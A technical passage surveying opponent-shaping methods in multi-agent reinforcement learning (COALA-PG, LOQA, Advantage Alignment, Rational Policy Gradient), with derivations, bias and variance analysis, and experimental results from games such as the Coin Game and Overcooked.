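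In the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues used a meta-policy that read the last batch of games and passed a short vector of numbers to agent 1's policy network. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.6 each, compared with 4.3 each for two PPO agents. When an M-FOS agent played a PPO agent, the M-FOS agent scored 44.3 and the PPO agent scored −24.6. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which simplifies M-FOS, notes that the original averages over a batch of games at each update, a step that the M-FOS paper does not discuss in detail. This averaging gives the agent information about the whole batch from which the opponent learns.

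### COALA-PG: credit for a shared batch

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) presents COALA-PG as the first unbiased policy-gradient algorithm for learning-aware agents that uses no higher-order derivatives. Its gradient estimate accounts for other agents learning from a batch of noisy games at a time.

The score-function argument shows how an estimator can have both properties. Suppose the opponent plays $B$ games in parallel, updates its policy, and then plays another batch. If we treat the whole sequence of batches and updates as one long episode, differentiating its log-probability leaves only agent 1's own scores, as in the sampling correction.

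The remaining question is which rewards should multiply each score. A move in game $b$ can affect the later rewards of that game. By changing the opponent's update, it can also affect the rewards of every game in later batches. If $G_{b,l}$ is what remains to be earned in game $b$ after move $l$, and $G'_{b'}$ is the reward from game $b'$ in all later batches, the gradient of the average return is

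$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_l\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_{b,l}|h_{b,l})\Big(G_{b,l}+\sum_{b'=1}^{B}G'_{b'}\Big)\right],$$

where $h_{b,l}$ is the history that agent 1 has observed. This extends the sampling correction to any number of opponent updates.

A programmer can easily miss the sum over $b'$ by treating the $B$ parallel games as separate histories and crediting a move in game 1 only with later rewards in game 1. Each game supplies only $1/B$ of the opponent's update, so this mistake shrinks the shaping term by a factor of $B$, as dividing by the batch size does in E-MAML implementations.

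"Unbiased" here means unbiased with respect to the average return after the opponent's noisy updates, so there is no plug-in bias. The drawback is the same high variance as in the sampling correction.

COALA-PG does not need the opponent's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues use sequence models that take long histories of play as input. These histories contain evidence of how the other agents learn, so an agent can adjust to a fast or slow learner.

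### LOQA: shaping through action values

Both of these methods have to wait for the opponent to learn. LOQA avoids waiting by assuming that the opponent's policy already follows from its action values. An action value $Q^2(s,b)$ is the return that the opponent can expect if it takes action $b$ in state $s$ and then plays as usual. The assumed policy is a softmax, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

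$$\hat\pi^2(b|s)=\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

Agent 1's replies affect these values. If it starts punishing defection, the value of defecting falls, and so does the predicted probability of the opponent defecting. Agent 1 can therefore differentiate the prediction with respect to $\theta^1$, even though the prediction does not include the opponent's real parameters.

In practice, LOQA differentiates only the value of the action that the opponent took, which it estimates from the rest of the recorded game. The values of the other actions come from a neural network and count as constants. The shaping term for each round is then

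$$A^1_t\,\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_t|s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t).$$

Apart from the middle factor, this is the product of two first-order quantities: how much the opponent's action benefited agent 1, and how agent 1's later play affects the value of that action.

Variance is still a concern. *LOQA* reports that plain REINFORCE estimates of the opponent's action values gave poor results because they were so noisy, so the method uses Loaded DiCE. But LOQA differentiates only once, and Loaded DiCE's parameter $\lambda$, which discounts past dependencies, doesn't affect first derivatives. The benefit must therefore come from using advantages instead of raw rewards.

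The main source of bias is the softmax. It ties the opponent's predicted behaviour to the size of the payoffs, so multiplying every reward by 10 makes the predicted policy much closer to deterministic. The softmax also never assigns an action a probability of exactly one, which the researchers give as one reason LOQA's learned version of tit-for-tat was not fully deterministic. Another reason they give is that once almost every training game consisted of mutual cooperation, agents had little experience of defection and became less likely to retaliate.

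### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* simplifies LOQA until no derivative of an opponent model remains. It assumes that the opponent tries to maximize its own return and that its policy is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the opponent favours better actions. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\hat\pi^2(b|s)=\beta Q^2(s,b)-\log Z(s).$$

The normalizing term $Z(s)$ is the same for every action and agent 1's advantage averages to zero in each state, so the product of the advantage and the gradient of $\log Z$ averages to zero. This leaves $\beta A^1_t\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)$. The gradient of $Q^2$ is an ordinary policy gradient, built from agent 1's later scores and the opponent's later advantages.

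Grouping the terms by the later round turns the whole method into a change to the advantage. Agent 1 runs a standard policy-gradient algorithm but replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t .$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, agent 1 had an advantage of 1 in the previous round and none before that, and its current action gives the opponent an advantage of −2. The added term is

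$$1\times0.9\times(0.9\times1)\times(-2)=-1.62 .$$

If the action's ordinary advantage is 1, its modified advantage is −0.62, so the agent learns to take it less often. The action would harm an opponent that has just helped the agent. Had the previous advantage been −1, the added term would have been +1.62, and the agent would have learned to retaliate.

The published formula discounts the past more heavily than its derivation supports. Regrouping the terms as in the derivation gives each pair of rounds the weight $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the later round, however far apart the two are. The formula also multiplies this weight by $\gamma^{t-k+1}$, where $k$ is the earlier round. At $\gamma=0.9$, this extra factor is about 0.31 for rounds ten apart. The effect is similar to setting $\lambda$ below 1 in Loaded DiCE. The researchers' code uses a different weighting, an undiscounted sum of past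 advantages divided by the number of rounds so far, because it worked better in practice.

### What the softmax assumption replaces

The two-round game shows how these terms compare with LOLA's. As before, agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after the opponent cooperates and with probability $b$ after it defects, and all probabilities start at one half. The last row uses the weights from the direct derivation.

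| | for $a$ (after cooperation) | for $b$ (after defection) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own gradient | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| LOLA's shaping term | +3.84η | −3.84η |
| LOQA's shaping term | +0.70 | −0.26 |
| Advantage Alignment's added term | +0.96β | −0.96β |

All three methods push the agent towards tit-for-tat. LOQA has no separate rate to set, and at these payoffs its term is large enough to make $a$ rise. Advantage Alignment raises $a$ only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, or 0.54 with the published discounting, so the experimenter still has to choose the shaping strength, as with LOLA's look-ahead rate.

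A threshold of 0.5 also appeared for a LOLA agent whose opponent takes natural gradient steps. For a tabular policy, a natural gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of each action by a factor proportional to $\exp(\eta A^2)$. An assumed policy proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2)$ responds to a change in the action values in the same way if $\beta=\eta$. Advantage Alignment therefore predicts much the same response as LOLA with a natural look-ahead step, but without computing the step. This explains both the shared threshold and the absence of the opponent's matrix $M_2$ from the Advantage Alignment update.

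*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* offers a different link, a theorem that LOLA performs a kind of Advantage Alignment, but the proof has two problems. It assumes that the opponent's score vectors for all states and actions are orthonormal. No policy with a choice of actions can satisfy this, because the scores in any state, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. The proof also expands the product of $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ and $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, instead of the shaping term. The natural-gradient argument is a firmer basis for the comparison.

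Even then, the forecast differs from LOLA's in one respect, because the added term connects the current action only to earlier rounds. In a single round of matching pennies, LOLA's mixed derivative is −0.25, while Advantage Alignment's added term is zero because there are no earlier rounds.

The assumption fails when the opponent's behaviour does not follow its action values. If the opponent in the two-round game cooperates half the time whatever happens, Advantage Alignment with a high $\beta$ still rewards its cooperation. This lowers agent 1's expected payoff by 0.48 per game and cannot change the opponent's behaviour. A slow learner is a milder case because it eventually responds to incentives, but less than the softmax predicts. *LOQA* names the assumption as the method's main limitation.

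Another theorem in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* states that the added term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium, because every action in use has zero advantage there. This avoids LOLA's failure in the tandem game. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium where the term vanishes, so agents have to learn to reciprocate before they settle into it.

Agent 1's parameterization still affects its update because, after computing $A^*_t$, the agent takes an ordinary gradient step on $\theta^1$, and its matrix $M_1$ multiplies that step as in naive learning or LOLA. A second version, Proximal Advantage Alignment, uses PPO's clipping to limit how much action probabilities change. Clipping may reduce the influence of $M_1$ but does not remove it. The unclipped version worked better in the Coin Game.

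### Noise and bias without second derivatives

Removing the second derivative does not remove the noise from pairs of rounds. If all scores and advantages are again independent with variance 1, Loaded DiCE's mixed derivative multiplies the advantage at step 100 by a coefficient with variance 199. The corresponding coefficient in Advantage Alignment contains the 99 earlier advantages and the current score, so its variance is 99. This is about half as large, but it grows in the same way with the length of the game.

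With $\gamma=0.9$, the published discount keeps the variance of that coefficient from exceeding about 4.3, but it underweights long delays. The agent also stores no simulated learning step and needs only one number per round, whereas LOLA needs a derivative for each of the opponent's parameters.

The agent estimates both advantages in the product from the same recorded game, which can bias the update. If it estimates its round-one advantage from the full sampled return, that estimate already includes the reward from its round-two reply, so the reply affects both factors. In the two-round game, the errors cancel at $a=1/2$. With $b$ and $q$ still at one half, the average added term for $a$ is about 1.9 times its correct size at $a=0.9$ and about a third of its correct size at $a=0.1$. Averaging over more games does not remove the bias, because the error occurs within each game.

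An accurate value function helps. If the agent uses generalized advantage estimation with $\tau=0$, the round-one estimate contains only the first reward and a prediction of the rest, so the actual reply cannot affect it. LOQA used one-step advantages like this. Advantage Alignment also uses generalized advantage estimation, and the size of its bias depends on $\tau$ and the accuracy of the learned values.

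### Comparisons with POLA and LOLA-DiCE

The clearest comparison with POLA is in the 3×3 Coin Game, where *LOQA* evaluated ten trained agents of each kind. LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, LOQA agents lost 0.05 points per step and POLA agents lost 0.03. LOQA therefore matched POLA's behaviour at this grid size but did not improve on it.

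The difference was in training time. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, LOQA took two hours and POLA took eight. The appendix reports only 15 minutes for LOQA, with a batch of 512 games instead of 8,192 and a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.7. The two descriptions probably refer to different runs, so LOQA was between four and about thirty times faster.

The gap widened on larger grids. POLA and M-FOS never met the threshold on grids larger than 3×3, while every LOQA run met it on grids up to 6×6 and two of three did on 7×7. The researchers raised LOQA's batch size to 2,048 games for these tests but did not retune the other two methods, which may explain part of the gap.

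*LOQA* attributes its speed to having no inner loop, which also saves the memory that POLA needs for its simulated opponent steps. The memory saving is inferred from how the algorithms work, since the paper reports no memory measurements.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents performed about as well as LOQA agents when ten runs of each played against ten runs of LOQA, POLA, M-FOS and several fixed policies. The Advantage Alignment agents trained in 30 minutes on an A100, but this time is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the games lasted 16 steps and the penalty for losing a coin was 3 points instead of 2. In the full-history prisoner's dilemma, ten runs each learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat in about 50 minutes.

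None of these papers ran LOLA-DiCE in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found that LOLA-DiCE failed even in a simplified, fully cooperative version of the game. The evidence that first-order methods do better than LOLA-DiCE is therefore indirect, because it combines two results: LOQA and Advantage Alignment match POLA, and POLA beat LOLA-DiCE in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

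LOQA and Advantage Alignment changed the training opponents as well as the learning rule. Both trained each agent against copies of itself and against up to 10,000 stored earlier versions. Removing either feature from LOQA made agents somewhat less cooperative and easier to exploit, but the method still worked.

### Larger games and language models

Advantage Alignment needs little computation, which made it possible to try shaping in much larger settings such as Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. For several opponents, it replaces $A^2_t$ with the sum of all the other agents' advantages, so each additional agent adds one number per round, whereas LOLA would need to simulate another learner.

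The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a policy trained to exploit the others scores 1. No baseline scored above 0.94. Because 1.63 is the best of ten results, it better indicates what the method can achieve than how reliably it does so.

The behaviour that agents learned also depended on $\beta$, which sets the strength of the shaping. At $\beta = 0.5$, agents in most runs learned to eat as fast as possible. At $\beta = 1$, they guarded their own bushes and drove others away, which gave the best evaluation score. At $\beta = 2$, they left enough apples for the bushes to survive and earned the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them. The look-ahead rate has a similar effect on the behaviour LOLA agents learn in the prisoner's dilemma.

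In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used the same estimator in InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over a century of climate risk. They found that the simulation was hardly a social dilemma with its original settings, because even investors who effectively ignored profit did not change the outcome much. They therefore made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with extra rewards for sustainable investment. The Advantage Alignment agents also spent much less on mitigation and reached the same final level of climate risk.

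This comparison tests shaping against ordinary learning, not against other shaping estimators. Duque and colleagues consider LOLA and M-FOS hard to scale beyond simple games. LOQA does not suit the simulation because companies choose a continuous share of their capital to spend, which turns the sum in LOQA's softmax into an intractable integral. Advantage Alignment avoids this integral by dropping the normalizing term.

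Second-order estimation is even harder with language models, because they have billions of weights and an agent usually cannot access another agent's weights. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* aims to train models that cooperate and resist exploitation. It uses Advantage Alignment because the method needs little compute and has performed well in complex games. The estimator is a first-order policy gradient with modified advantages, so it fits standard reinforcement learning for language models.

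That paper interprets the product of the opponent's advantage and agent 1's score as the update agent 1 would make to help the opponent. Advantage Alignment adds this update when the interaction has gone well for agent 1 and subtracts it when the interaction has gone badly. An ordinary gradient method then updates the language model's weights. Training all the weights therefore gives a different step from training only a small added set, even with the same policy and advantages.

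### Rational Policy Gradient

Researchers still use second-order estimation where the shaping agent can know exactly how the other agent learns. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test and strengthen cooperative agents. In a cooperative game, a partner trained to find an agent's weaknesses by lowering its score can resort to sabotage, such as refusing to work, which teaches the agent nothing.

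The problem also appears when researchers try to train a varied population by rewarding pairs for scoring well together and badly with members of other pairs. Consider a game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two sensible pairs are A with C and B with E, and pairing B with C scores 0. If the first pair switches from C to D, its own score drops by only 0.1, but pairing B with its new move scores −1. Ordinary diversity training leads the first pair to make this switch, even though C is better than D whatever the partner plays.

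Rational Policy Gradient prevents sabotage by separating two roles. Base agents, which the experimenter wants to keep, learn only to maximize their own reward. Each trains with a manipulator, a temporary partner that tries to steer what the base agent learns. A manipulator can never lead a base agent to prefer D, because no partner makes D the best choice. One update has four steps:

1. Copy the base agents and let the copies take one or more learning steps with their manipulators.
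2. Let the updated copies play each other and measure the experimenter's objective, such as low scores between different pairs.
3. Differentiate this objective through the copies' learning steps and update the manipulators.
4. Discard the copies and let the real base agents take one ordinary learning step with their manipulators.

Step 3 is a shaping update, and Lauffer and colleagues estimate its derivatives with Loaded DiCE. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 in matrix games and 0.99 elsewhere, so pairs of moves that are far apart keep most of their weight. These values are close to what a shaping agent needs and much higher than those that worked well in the single-agent Cheetah experiments. As usual, error also comes from noise in the second derivatives, a small bias from $\lambda$, errors in the value function, and the finite batches used for the copies' steps.

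The update depends on the base agents' parameters by design. Foerster and colleagues had to guess how an opponent would learn, but here the experimenter trains both sides and knows the weights, the rewards and the optimizer. The forecast is still not always exact, because the copies' learning rate was ten times the real one in matrix games and four times the real one in one of the larger environments. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a larger rate extends the forecast further ahead without more steps.

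Experiments in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, compared three ways of training a varied population. One of these, CoMeDi, is an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with another agent from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

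The low scores in the first two rows came from agents that blocked the plate dispenser when they were paired with an unfamiliar partner. The high score in the last row suggests that this kitchen allows little real diversity, since agents do badly together only if training rewards them for it.

The method also found real weaknesses. One agent that scored 240 with its usual partner scored 4.6 with a partner that walked around the kitchen in the opposite direction. In a simpler coin-collecting game, the most effective attack reduced the score of an agent trained by self-play from 0.98 to 0.16, but reduced the score of one trained with a form of Rational Policy Gradient only from 0.93 to 0.84. Another attack barely affected the self-play agent, so a high score against one attack is weak evidence of robustness.

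Lauffer and colleagues report that the second-order estimates had high variance and needed large batches, from 128 to 512, to keep learning stable. Training a diverse population took about twice as long because it has twice as many agents, and adding manipulators slowed it by roughly another factor of three. They used a simple actor-critic algorithm because they worried that PPO's clipping would interfere with the higher derivatives. They have no proof that the base agents converge to rational policies. In several matrix games, more look-ahead steps stopped the agents from cycling, though rock-paper-scissors needed more than eight.

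They suggest that shaping without higher-order derivatives, as in M-FOS, might reduce the computation the method needs. Advantage Alignment would be harder to use instead because its formula multiplies advantages from the same game, whereas a manipulator plays with a base agent in one game and is judged by how that agent later performs with someone else.
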